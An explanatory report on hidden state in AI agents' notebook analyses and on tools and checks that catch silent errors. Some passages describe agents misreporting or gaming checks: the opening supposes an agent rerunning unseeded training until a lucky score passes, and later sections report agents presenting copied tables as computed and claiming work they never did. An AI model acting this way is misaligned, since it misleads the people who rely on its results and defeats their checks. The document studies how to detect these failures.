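Randomness can make a result misleading even when the code is correct. Output consistency only requires the results to match some possible clean run, even an unlikely one. If an agent reruns an unseeded training cell until it gets a lucky score, FlowBook will report the notebook as clean, because a clean run could have produced that score.

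## Which ways of running agent code prevent hidden state, and what do they cost?

FlowBook lets cells run in any order and blocks the ones that could cause trouble. A harness can instead change how it runs code, so that leftover values have less chance to affect the result. There are four main approaches:

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean run before accepting a result | The result doesn't depend on leftover variables | Leftover files | The notebook's full running time |
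| A fresh process for every step | No step can read an old variable | Outdated files, or files changed twice | Saving and loading data at every step |
| Automatic reruns of dependent cells | Results update when a variable gets a new value | Changes made inside an existing table | Stricter coding rules and unplanned slow reruns |
| Checkpoints | Variables return to their earlier values | Changes to files and databases | Storage, and a delay after each cell |

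None of these ways of running agent code catches an error that occurs on every run, such as the join that dropped 200 customers' loans. Nearly all measurements of their overhead come from notebooks written by people.

### Checking a result with a clean run

A clean run doesn't stop hidden state from arising, but it can keep a number that depends on hidden state out of the final report. A thorough version has five steps:

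1. Start a new kernel.
2. Give the notebook an empty output folder, and keep the input data in a separate folder that the code can't change.
3. Set a fixed seed for every library that draws random numbers.
4. Run every cell once from top to bottom.
5. Compare the outputs with those the agent reported, using a tolerance chosen before the run.

The empty folder matters because a new kernel clears variables but not files. Suppose an agent's notebook contains these cells:

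```python
# Cell 2
adults = people[people["age"] >= 18]
adults.to_csv("adults_v2.csv", index=False)

# Cell 3
data = pd.read_csv("adults.csv")
print(len(data))
```

An earlier version of cell 2 used an age limit of 21 and saved 9,000 rows as `adults.csv`. The agent corrected the limit to 18, which gives 10,000 rows, and changed the file name, but did not update cell 3. In a new kernel, cell 3 still reads the old file and prints 9000. This matches the saved output, so the notebook passes the check. If the output folder were empty, cell 3 would stop with a `FileNotFoundError`.

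Lu and colleagues compared ways of updating a notebook after an edit. Their full-rerun method, which first deleted every file the notebook had created, was the only one that handled all the in-place changes correctly. They attribute this partly to deleting those files.

The right tolerance depends on the output. Row counts should match exactly, but a model's score may vary between runs. Jin and colleagues allowed for this with a t-test on the average score from up to ten runs, but such a test is easier to pass with fewer runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, a test at the usual 5% level detects a difference once the average of ten runs is off by about 0.014. With three runs, the average can be off by almost 0.05 and still pass. A fixed limit, such as 0.01, stays the same however many runs there are.

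A notebook can get a high overall reproducibility score even when its most important result has changed. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), which covers 443 notebooks from research repositories, measures the share of code cells whose output is identical to the original. A notebook with 20 code cells would score 95% if only one output changed, even if that output was the model's accuracy.

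No published study seems to have put a large set of agent-written notebooks through this procedure, so the share that would pass is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Freund and colleagues, whose agent repaired 48 notebooks, six of which gave different outputs at first, but people had written the original code.

In some products, a clean run is optional. Snowflake's *Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop*, a guide to an agent that works in a Jupyter kernel, advises users to ask for a restart and a full rerun if results "stop making sense after many iterations". This advice doesn't help when an error produces a plausible result, such as the 81% accuracy that came from appending the same rows three times.

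### When training takes 50 minutes

Suppose a notebook takes 2 minutes to load data, 3 to prepare it, 50 to train a model and 1 to evaluate it. A clean run takes 56 minutes, even if the agent has changed only the title of a plot. If the agent makes ten changes, the cost depends on when it checks them:

| Policy | Total time for clean runs |
|---|---|
| After every change | 560 minutes |
| Once, at the end | 56 minutes |
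| After every change, with a saved model | 60 minutes |

One run at the end takes little compute time, but by then the agent may have used wrong numbers to choose between models. If the final run gives a different result, the agent also has to work out which of the ten changes caused the difference.

The 35 Kaggle notebooks that Li, Gor and colleagues tested in *ElasticNotebook* (2023) took between three minutes and almost nine hours to run. Most notebooks are probably much faster. The median running time in Freund and colleagues' test was 98 seconds, although they excluded notebooks that took an hour or more.

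Saving the model looks like the best of both, because each clean run then takes only 6 minutes:

```python
# Cell 3
if os.path.exists("model.pkl"):
    model = joblib.load("model.pkl")
else:
    model = train_model(train)          # 50 minutes
    joblib.dump(model, "model.pkl")
```

But suppose the agent finds that cell 2 wrongly removed 2,000 customers, and corrects it. The training table grows from 10,000 rows to 12,000, with the same columns. The next clean run loads the existing `model.pkl`, which was trained on the original 10,000 rows. The run finishes without an error, and the agent reports the old model's accuracy as the result of the correction.

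Starting with an empty output folder would expose the problem, but the model would have to train again for 50 minutes. Loading the saved file avoids that wait but leaves the slowest cell unchecked. A reasonable compromise is to use the file while working and delete it before the final clean run.

### A fresh process for every step

A harness can also run each step as a separate program that reads its inputs from files and writes its results to files. *Beyond the Shell* (Manz, Scolnick and Agrawal) describes this as the default for coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which run commands through a shell.

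This would have prevented the accuracy score from the wrong model. When the gradient boosting step failed, its process would have ended, and the next process would not have had the old logistic regression in memory under the name `model`.

However, the files can contain the same kind of error. Here is the income transformation as a separate program:

```python
# prepare.py
train = pd.read_csv("train.csv")
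train["income"] = np.log(1 + train["income"])
train.to_csv("train.csv", index=False)
```

Running the program twice turns an income of 50,000 into 2.47, as it did in the notebook. The program should write to a new file, such as `train_log.csv`, instead of overwriting `train.csv`.

Passing everything through files is also difficult. When Li and colleagues saved each variable from 60 notebooks to its own file, they could restore only 20 of the notebooks correctly. Nineteen contained objects that the software couldn't save, such as generators. In the other 21, saving variables separately broke the links between them. For example, if a program saves and reloads a plot's figure and axes separately, drawing on the axes no longer changes the figure.

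Saving all the variables in a single file preserved those links, so only the 19 notebooks failed. An agent can avoid many of these problems by passing on only tables and trained models, but it must still spend time loading them at every step. Agents also sometimes repeat a lot of work when their variables don't persist.

### How marimo decides what to rerun

marimo is an open-source Python notebook that keeps variables in memory and automatically reruns the cells affected by a change. marimo's *Running cells* explains that it reads each cell's code, without running it, and makes two lists. The cell's definitions are the global variables it creates, and its references are the global variables it reads but doesn't create. marimo then draws an arrow from each cell to every cell that reads one of its definitions. When a cell runs, marimo also runs every cell that can be reached by following the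 arrows.

In the cutoff example, the arrows go from cell 5, which sets `cutoff`, to cell 6, which computes `flagged`, and then to cell 7, which prints the mean. If the agent changes the cutoff to 0.3 and runs cell 5, marimo also runs cells 6 and 7 and prints the correct mean of 0.75.

The arrows also set the order in which cells run, so the cells' position on the page doesn't matter. This works only if each global variable is defined in just one cell and the arrows never form a loop, so marimo rejects a cell that defines a name already defined in another. This rule would have blocked the repeated append, the second version of `prepare` and the reuse of `mean` for both an age and an accuracy.

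When the user deletes or modifies a cell, marimo removes the variables that cell defined. If an agent rewrites the cell that trains `model` and the new version fails, the old model is gone and marimo doesn't run the cells that depend on it, so the false gradient boosting score could not appear.

One drawback is that a small edit can trigger a slow rerun. If the agent changes how it prepares the data, marimo immediately starts the 50-minute training cell. Users can choose a lazy mode that marks the affected cells as stale instead of running them, but the agent then has to notice the marks.

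marimo at least avoids unnecessary reruns. In Lu and colleagues' small test notebooks, it reran exactly the cells it needed to whenever the code followed its rules. ipyflow, which tracks dependencies while code runs, accepts a wider range of code but reran an average of 2.8 times as many cells as necessary in real notebooks. After a change to one model's learning rate, it spent more than 1,500 extra seconds, mostly on refitting unrelated models.

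### An agent inside a live marimo notebook

Manz and colleagues, who work on marimo, built an interface called marimo pair that lets an agent work in a running notebook. In an earlier version, the agent inspected the notebook with a fixed set of tools and changed it by editing the file. The tools often didn't provide the information the agent needed next. Errors appeared only in the notebook, so the agent couldn't tell whether an edit had worked.

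In marimo pair, the agent has one tool, which runs Python code in the notebook's kernel. It works like this:

1. The agent explores the data with ordinary Python. It can read all the notebook's variables, but any new names it creates disappear when the call ends.
2. To change the notebook itself, the agent uses a special Python module to create, edit or run cells. marimo holds these operations until the agent has listed them all.
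3. Before applying them, marimo checks for invalid syntax, names defined in more than one cell, and loops between cells. If any check fails, it rejects the whole batch.
4. If the checks pass, marimo applies the changes, reruns the dependent cells and updates the notebook file.

This separates temporary exploration from the code the agent delivers, so the agent can try five ways of summarising a table without leaving five sets of variables behind. The final notebook is also an ordinary Python file that a person can open and rerun.

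The three checks take place before any cell runs, so they can't prevent partial execution, where a cell changes a table and then stops at an error. Manz and colleagues have not yet evaluated marimo pair, so there is no evidence on whether agents make fewer mistakes with it than in Jupyter.

### Testing marimo's claim on two cells

Manz and colleagues write that marimo guarantees "no hidden cross-cell state". Freund and colleagues object that it doesn't track in-place changes to tables, so it can miss a dependency or apply a correction twice. Two cells are enough to test the claim:

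```python
# Cell 1
sales = pd.DataFrame({"price": [100.0, 200.0]})

# Cell 2
sales["price"] = sales["price"] * 1.2
print(sales["price"].sum())
```

The first run prints 360. The agent then changes the factor to 1.1 and reruns cell 2. By marimo's rules, cell 2 reads `sales` but defines nothing, because it only changes a column inside an existing table. marimo has no reason to rerun cell 1, so the new factor multiplies prices that already include the old one:

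| Point in the session | Total price |
|---|---|
| After cell 1 | 300 |
| After cell 2 with a factor of 1.2 | 360 |
| After cell 2 with a factor of 1.1 | 396 |
| After a clean run of the edited code | 330 |

Deleting cell 2 doesn't undo its change to the prices. marimo removes the variables that a deleted cell defined, but this cell defined none, so the prices still add up to 396.

The objection is therefore correct. According to marimo's documentation, marimo does not track these changes, and users should modify a table in the cell that creates it or create a new variable. If cell 2 instead computed `taxed = sales["price"] * 1.1` and printed the sum of `taxed`, the result would be 330 on every run. The guarantee depends on users following this advice, which marimo doesn't enforce. Lu and colleagues found that marimo blocked cells that redefined another cell's variable but gave no warning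 about in-place changes or changes to files.

In-place changes can also leave the order in which cells run undefined. On marimo's help forum, a user described replacing missing values in a table in one cell and plotting the table in another. The notebook worked in the editor, but in the published version the plot seemed to run first. This was probably because both cells read the table and neither defined anything the other needed, so marimo had no dependency between them. marimo's *Troubleshooting* suggests creating one by having one cell read a variable that the other defines.

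marimo's *Python notebooks as dataflow graphs* defends the decision not to track in-place changes. It argues that tracking would catch more dependencies but never all of them, and users would no longer be able to predict which cells would rerun. That is a good argument against rerunning cells on the basis of incomplete information. It is a weaker argument against warning the user. FlowBook, for example, rejects in-place changes without first predicting every dependency.

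The same gap may affect marimo pair's temporary workspace. New names disappear after each call, but Manz and colleagues don't mention copying the notebook's tables. If an agent runs `sales.dropna(inplace=True)` while exploring, rows with missing values may disappear from the table that every other cell uses.

### Running every cell from the state above it

*Plainbook* would print 330 in the two-cell example. It saves the variables before and after each cell and always runs a cell from the state that the cell above it produced. When the agent reruns cell 2, Plainbook starts from the original prices of 100 and 200, without having to track how cell 2 changed the table.

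If the user runs an unchanged cell whose output is still valid, Plainbook returns the saved output. When the user edits a cell, Plainbook treats that cell and every cell below it as out of date. This is simple but can be slow. Suppose cell 3 draws a plot and cell 4 trains a model for 50 minutes. If the user edits the plot and then runs cell 5, Plainbook repeats the training even though the model doesn't depend on the plot, whereas marimo would not.

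Plainbook also regenerates code. Its users describe each step in plain language, and a language model writes the Python. After a user edits an early step, the model reviews the code of every later step, because the meaning of a variable may have changed. The model is instructed to keep code that still works, but Plainbook's developers describe the process as slow and overly cautious, since most of the later code is usually still valid.

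Plainbook's saved states don't include anything outside Python. If a cell adds a student to a database and the user edits and reruns the cell, the database contains two students. Plainbook can't restore open files either. If an input file changes, the user has to clear all the saved states and start again.

### Restoring a session with ElasticNotebook

Li and colleagues designed ElasticNotebook to move a session to another computer, or to resume one after a shutdown. It records which variables each cell reads and changes, and how long the cell takes to run. When the user asks to save the session, it decides which variables to store and which to recreate by rerunning cells. It chooses the set of stored variables *S* that minimises

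Σ (α × save time + load time) + Σ rerun time

The first sum covers the variables in *S*, and the second covers the cells needed to recreate the other variables. The weight α is low when the time spent saving variables hardly matters, for example because the user has gone home.

In their example, one cell loads a table in 3 minutes, and others split it in 1, fit a model in 20 and evaluate it in 10. The table is slow to save, while the model and the evaluation plot are quick. Times are in minutes:

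| Plan | Save and restore | Restore only |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun all four cells | 34 | 34 |
| Save every variable | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| Save the model and plot; reload and split the table | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Save the table, model and plot; split the table again | 11.6 | 3.3 |

The paper gives 33 minutes for the full rerun, but its cell times add up to 34. For a planned move, it is best to store only the objects that are small and slow to recompute. If all that matters is how long the user waits after a restart, it is worth saving the table too.

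ElasticNotebook correctly restored all 60 test notebooks, including unfinished homework with errors and cells run out of order. On the notebooks used for timing, restoring took 94% to 99% less time than rerunning every cell, and monitoring added less than 2.5% to the running time.

A correctly restored session is not necessarily reproducible. ElasticNotebook prevents the missing variables that follow a reset, but it preserves hidden state because it recreates the result of running the cells in the order they originally ran, including repeats. If an agent has appended the same 200 rows to a 1,000-row table three times, the restored table will have 1,600 rows.

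ElasticNotebook saves only the current variables, not values that the code has overwritten, so the harness can undo a failed cell only if it saved the session before running that cell. ElasticNotebook also doesn't capture variables stored inside imported modules, and it assumes that library versions and external data stay the same. Rerunning a cell can draw different random numbers or repeat an outside action, such as uploading a file. Li and colleagues propose letting users mark such cells, but their prototype doesn't detect them.

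### Going back to an earlier cell with NBRewind

*Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (Azaz, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) introduces NBRewind, a system for notebooks that send work to several computers. NBRewind saves a checkpoint after every cell so that it can return to an earlier point. To limit storage, it saves only the variables that the cell might have changed.

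In the income example, a harness with these checkpoints could restore both tables to their state before cell 4 failed. The corrected cell would then turn 50,000 into 10.82 in both tables. NBRewind can't save some objects, such as a live connection to another computer, so it reruns the code that created them. Rerunning the code makes a new connection but doesn't undo anything the failed cell did through the old one.

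NBRewind has separate kernels for recording a notebook and repeating it. In tests on five scientific notebooks, recording increased the running time by an average of 18% (range 1% to 42%). Repeating an unchanged notebook was 18.4 times as fast as running it normally. When the researchers changed the code or added data, the average speed-up was only 2.08 times.

The repeat kernel gets its large speed-up by returning the saved output of any cell that hasn't changed instead of running it again. Azaz and colleagues present this as a way for a collaborator to verify results, but reusing an output can't reveal that it was wrong when it was saved. An independent check still requires a clean run.

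For work sent to other computers, NBRewind has a better safeguard than the `model.pkl` example, which checked only whether a file existed. NBRewind computes a fingerprint from each task's code and the contents of its input files, and reuses a result only if the fingerprint matches. If the training table grew from 10,000 rows to 12,000, the fingerprint would change and NBRewind would train the model again.

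This works only if the fingerprint covers everything that affects the result. Azaz and colleagues give the example of a command that runs `process.sh` on a set of data files. If the user lists the data files as inputs but forgets the script, NBRewind won't detect an edit to the script and will return the old result. In their tests, they also assume that existing input files never change. If an agent corrects `train.csv` outside the notebook, the cell that loads it still has the same code, so the repeat kernel may restore the old table.

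## How can reported results be checked against the code and data?

Rerunning a notebook in a fresh session can confirm that its code still produces the reported number. To check whether that number is correct, an agent also has to examine the data. It can test the data partway through the analysis, trace the number back to the step that produced it, or recompute the result in a different way.

### Checking the data between steps

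The join that dropped 200 of 1,000 loans raised the reported repayment rate from 80% to 90%. A few extra lines would have stopped it:

```python
# Cell 3
data = loans.merge(incomes, on="customer_id", validate="many_to_one")
assert len(data) == len(loans), f"{len(loans)} loans became {len(data)}"
assert data["income"].notna().all()
assert data["income"].between(0, 10_000_000).all()
```

The first assertion fails with the message "1000 loans became 800". A row count alone would miss the error if `incomes` also listed 200 of the remaining customers twice, because the join would lose 200 loans and duplicate 200 others, leaving the total at 1,000. The `validate` option raises an error if any customer appears twice in `incomes`. The last two lines check for missing and implausible incomes. A suitable range check would also have caught the incomes that were log-transformed twice. The cell is safe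 to rerun after a failed assertion because the join writes to a new variable.

Some calculations skip missing values without changing the number of rows in the table. KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a small test from September 2026 by the data scientist Nate Rosidi, used a file of 352 Olympic records in which 226 heights were blank. When Rosidi asked whether height helps an athlete win a medal, the model compared the average heights of medallists and other athletes. Pandas leaves blanks out of an average, so the comparison covered only 126 records, and the answer left this out. The blanks also weren't random, since 54% of the records with a height included a medal, compared with 23% of those without.

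An assertion also depends on the agent expecting the correct result. An agent that thinks the join should drop customers without an income could write 800 as the expected count, and the check would pass.

### How RADAR rejects a step

*Fail Loudly* introduces RADAR, a system that makes some of these checks automatically. The case for RADAR is based on the audit in which 405 of 580 failed runs gave wrong results that looked normal. Those runs came from DS-STAR, an agent that already checks its own work. In *DS-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model reads the question, the plan, the code and its output after each round, and decides whether they are sufficient. If not, the agent adds a step or goes back and replaces a faulty one.

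RADAR first searches the files for relevant material, noting where each item came from and how much of the file it has inspected. The agent then has to submit every step as one of eight types of operation. These are the main ones:

| Operation | What the agent specifies | What RADAR records |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | A file to load | Column names, number of rows, a preview |
| Probe | A table and some of its columns | How often values occur, their range, the share missing |
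| Query | SQL code, the input tables, a name for the result | The result's columns, number of rows and visible rows |
| Python | Code, inputs, a name for the result | Values, printed output, files created |
| Answer | The final result and its type | Whether the type and any required files are correct |

The remaining three find files, run shell commands and stack tables from several files. Each operation leaves an execution record, which RADAR uses to check later operations on the same data.

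One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An ordinary agent merged them without specifying which rows belonged together. In SQL, such a merge looks roughly like this:

```sql
SELECT a.name, b.name
FROM ranking_a AS a, ranking_b AS b
```

This pairs every row of one ranking with every row of the other, giving 5 × 5 = 25 rows. The query runs and the table looks normal, but only five of its rows match first place with first place, second with second, and so on. RADAR deals with the merge before it runs:

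1. The agent submits the merge and names both rankings as inputs.
2. RADAR looks up their execution records, which give five rows for each.
3. Both inputs have more than one row and the query has no pairing condition, so RADAR rejects it.
4. RADAR asks for a pairing condition or a statement that the agent really wants every combination.
5. The agent pairs the entries by rank and gets five rows.

Another rule rejects a filter on a text value that the column doesn't contain, but only if RADAR has a complete list of the column's values. Let *d* be the number of distinct values in the column, ignoring blanks, *L* the list that Probe returned, and τ the longest list that RADAR will accept. The list is complete if

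0 < *d* ≤ τ and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*

which means that it has *d* entries and no repeats. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects `country = 'United States'` and returns the two valid values. If the agent has seen only a preview, RADAR lets the filter run, because "United States" might appear further down.

RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist in the inputs. A query that returns no rows might be correct, so RADAR accepts the result but sends the agent information about the values and keys involved.

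The join that dropped 200 loans named `customer_id` as its key, so these rules would not have stopped it. RADAR would have recorded that 1,000 rows went in and 800 came out, but the agent would still have had to notice the loss. In a similar case in *Fail Loudly*, a join lost a whole year of data, and the agent repaired it after inspecting the result and finding the gap.

### Which errors RADAR reduced

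*Fail Loudly* compares RADAR and DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks. Both used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The counts of silent errors come from an audit of the runs that scored zero:

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| – from a wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
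| – from a wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The number of runs with transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, while the number with scope or selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161. This is probably because RADAR can flag an error only when an operation conflicts with the recorded data, and choosing the wrong data often creates no conflict.

In one question, Rosidi asked for the average delivery time in a file of customer orders. The model subtracted the shipping date from the delivery date and answered 2.6 days, but customers wait from the day they order, which gives 6.09 days. Both date columns exist and the subtraction is valid, so no check on the data can show which start date Rosidi intended. RADAR leaves that interpretation to the language model.

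The rejection rules and other runtime checks account for only part of the improvement. With them switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors. With the checks on but without the initial search for evidence, it made 409, slightly more than DS-STAR. The audit leaves out wrong answers that earned partial credit, so the true totals are probably higher for both agents.

Even with the checks, RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on the 104 tasks of the KramaBench benchmark. It averaged 89 seconds per task and cost $1.16 in total, compared with 307 seconds and $3.47 for DS-STAR.

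None of this tests RADAR on hidden state. Its records would show a table growing from 1,200 to 1,600 rows when an agent appended the same data again, but none of the rules described would reject the append.

### Tracing a number to its source

When an agent types a number into its report, nothing ties the text to the code. It can instead save each result with a description of where it came from:

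```python
# Cell 6
record = {
    "cell": 6,
    "model": type(model).__name__,
    "validation_rows": len(X_val),
    "validation_data": int(pd.util.hash_pandas_object(X_val).sum()),
    "accuracy": float(model.score(X_val, y_val)),
}
json.dump(record, open("accuracy.json", "w"))
```

In the case where gradient boosting never trained, the record would have shown 0.81 next to `LogisticRegression`, exposing the false label. After the repeated append, it would have listed 320 validation rows instead of 240. The fourth entry is a fingerprint of the table in memory because a fingerprint of the original file would not reflect changes the session made after loading it.

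The report should then take its figures from these records. A reviewer can ask for the record behind each number and treat any number without one as unsupported. Fei and colleagues describe a claim that would fail this check. An agent claimed "3–60× lower energy" for a small neural network, but the figure came from a ratio of operation counts rather than a measurement.

Checking that a reported number appears in the source is not enough, because the report may attach it to the wrong thing. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NumTrace* with 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares of a games company the Point72 investment group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

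They therefore check three things separately. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, the binding check tests whether the number refers to the right entity, quantity, period and unit, and the support check tests whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both. Across Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 95% to 99% of the scored numbers passed the value check and 85% to 95% passed the binding check. On questions about groups of investment firms, about 91% passed the value check but fewer than half passed the binding check. The agents worked from retrieved text with no other tools, so these rates don't carry over to notebooks, but the 0.81 was the same kind of error.

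The software that runs these checks also needs testing. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in their scorer, Claude's binding pass rate rose from 70.8% to 93.8% even though its answers had not changed.

Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, describe the problems caused by leaving out these links. They traced 26 hand-entered numbers in a materials laboratory's records. Software that read the attached instrument files returned the same number for 13 of them, a different number for 4, and no corresponding value for the other 9. One hardness value was 14.1 in the notebook but 8.97 when the software read the file again. It was impossible to tell from the notebook whether the file, the software or the choice of measurement had changed.

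Agents using the same notebook cited their source files, but in free text, which software can't easily check. Penkov and Shen added fields for the source file, the version of the program that read it, and any formula. The notebook can now extract each value again and flag differences. In two later studies that agents recorded, it found no differences.

### Computing the result another way

If the agent has made a mistake in one calculation, a second calculation that avoids the same steps may give a different answer. For the loans, the agent can compute the repayment rate without the join:

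```python
# Cell 4
reported = data["repaid"].mean()           # 0.9

# Cell 5
raw = pd.read_csv("loans.csv")
recomputed = raw["repaid"].sum() / len(raw)    # 0.8
assert abs(reported - recomputed) < 0.001
```

Cell 5 reads the file again, so it also avoids any leftover changes to `loans` in memory. Because the assertion fails, the agent goes back to the join.

Two calculations can agree because they share a mistake. If the agent had misunderstood which loans to include, it would probably have made the same error in both cells. Even a fresh session may not reveal the mistake, as the 184 missing eyes in Wu and colleagues' study showed.

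For a more independent check on their reference answers, Zhu and colleagues had a programmer who had not seen their code write a new version from the written rules. It matched on 443 of 444 answers. They point out that this confirms the code follows the rules, but not that the rules interpret the filings correctly. A financial analyst who checked an earlier version against the filings found problems with 33 of 853 answers. The problems led to fixes, so the two figures don't describe the same data, but the analyst could find mistakes that a second programmer working from the same rules would repeat.

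### What happens when agents rerun published work

Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, tested reruns on a larger scale with an agent called Artisan. They gave it 60 tables from 23 software-engineering papers, with the digits replaced by question marks, along with each paper's published code and data. Artisan had to write a script that would fill in the missing digits.

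Separate software ran the script in a fresh container and compared the output with the correct table. If some numbers were wrong, it revealed only those Artisan had got right. A language model then judged whether the script had computed the results or copied them.

With GPT-5.1, Artisan succeeded on 44 of the 60 tables. In 24 cases the script reproduced the table as completely as possible. In the other 20 it started from stored raw data, which is enough to test the final analysis but would not reveal a mistake in how the authors produced that data.

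Matching output alone is weak evidence that a script reproduces a result. When Baek and Pradel removed the judge that checked for copying, 21 of the 60 scripts reproduced the table by copying it. In a sample of 30 scripts that copied, 12 used stored result files, 7 took the table from the paper's PDF and 7 took saved outputs from notebooks.

Stored results can also disagree with the code beside them. Every agent in the test failed on the same ten tables, and for five of them, rerunning the code gave different numbers from those stored with it. The agents kept trying to reproduce the stored numbers until they ran out of steps. Treating the stored numbers as correct is the same mistake as trusting the stale accuracy of 0.91 in a saved notebook.

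Baek and Pradel found 20 tables, from 13 of the 23 papers, that disagreed with the published code or data. In nine cases, the published code or data differed from what the papers' authors had used. Five disagreements came from copying numbers by hand, four from rounding, and two from faults in the code or data. Baek and Pradel reported the 16 that weren't rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14. Rerunning the code revealed each disagreement, but a person had to work out whether the paper or the published material was wrong.

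Comparing a rerun with published results can reveal errors that rerunning the code alone would miss. For one table, the paper reported p-values adjusted for the number of tests, but the code saved the raw values before making the adjustment. Artisan's first script reproduced the raw values, which didn't match the published ones. Artisan then found the problem and added the adjustment. An agent checking its own analysis usually has no published table to compare with, so it would have got the same raw values on every rerun and could have missed the error.

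Baek and Pradel had already reproduced every table in their sample by hand, at least in part. They also excluded results that varied between runs or needed special hardware such as graphics processors, which rules out much of machine learning, so the 44 out of 60 doesn't estimate how many published tables are reproducible. Most of the errors they found were in work by people rather than agents.

### Asking a language model to review the result

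A language model can check for mistakes that nobody has written a rule for, but what it finds depends partly on the evidence it receives. Nam and colleagues tested DS-STAR's verifier with and without the code and its output. On 378 hard questions from the DABStep benchmark, accuracy was 45.2% when the verifier had both and 43.9%, or five fewer correct answers, when it had only the question and the plan. Most of the verifier's benefit therefore seems to come from judging the plan.

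A reviewer that can run its own code is more likely to find silent errors. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map. The code ran and saved an image without the zone, but the automatic reviewer marked the step correct. Other reviewers marked agents down for harmless errors, such as guessing a column name and then correcting it.

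They trained a small model to review each step by running code on the data. To test it, they had an agent answer each DABStep question 16 times and used different methods to choose one answer:

| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 38.0% |
| Review by a different general-purpose model | 36.9% |
| Review by the agent's own model | 39.8% |
| Trained reviewer, without running code | 38.9% |
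| Trained reviewer, running code | 40.9% |

The best reviewer beat a simple vote by 13 questions out of 450. It used about 21,000 tokens per review, three times as many as a reviewer that only read the work. This test measures how well a reviewer picks from several answers, so it doesn't show what share of errors the reviewer would catch in a single report.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares review by a second model with review by the original model in a fresh session. On code, the second model found 40.0% of the errors and the original model found 36.7%. But only 35.6% of the second model's reports were correct, compared with 46.9% for the original. For every 100 errors in the code, the second model raised roughly 72 false alarms and the original raised 42. The second model was better at finding factual errors and inconsistencies. Even the best two reviewers found only 26%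 to 31% of the errors that depended on the context of the work. RADAR's rules also help least with these errors.

Reviewers that work from a finished text are poor at catching numerical errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested model reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best method found 27% of the errors. Many of the missed errors involved inconsistent numbers, and in some cases the reviewer had noted the error while working but left it out of its final review.

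Rosidi also asked the model to review its answers, each in a new session with the data file attached. In the review of the delivery answer, the model ran code and corrected a false count of 50 orders to 40. It then approved the average of 2.6 days and a claim that shipping was getting faster. The claim compared an average of 3.2 days for orders from the first week with 1.0 for the third, but 7 of the 10 orders from the third week had not arrived yet, so that week's average included only the fast deliveries.

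The review of the height question made the answer worse. It didn't mention the 226 missing heights, and it replaced a correct average with one that Rosidi couldn't reproduce from the file. It then concluded that taller athletes seem to win more medals. KDnuggets's example tested three small files, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the review session ran no code, and a harness could have found this in the session's log and rejected the review.
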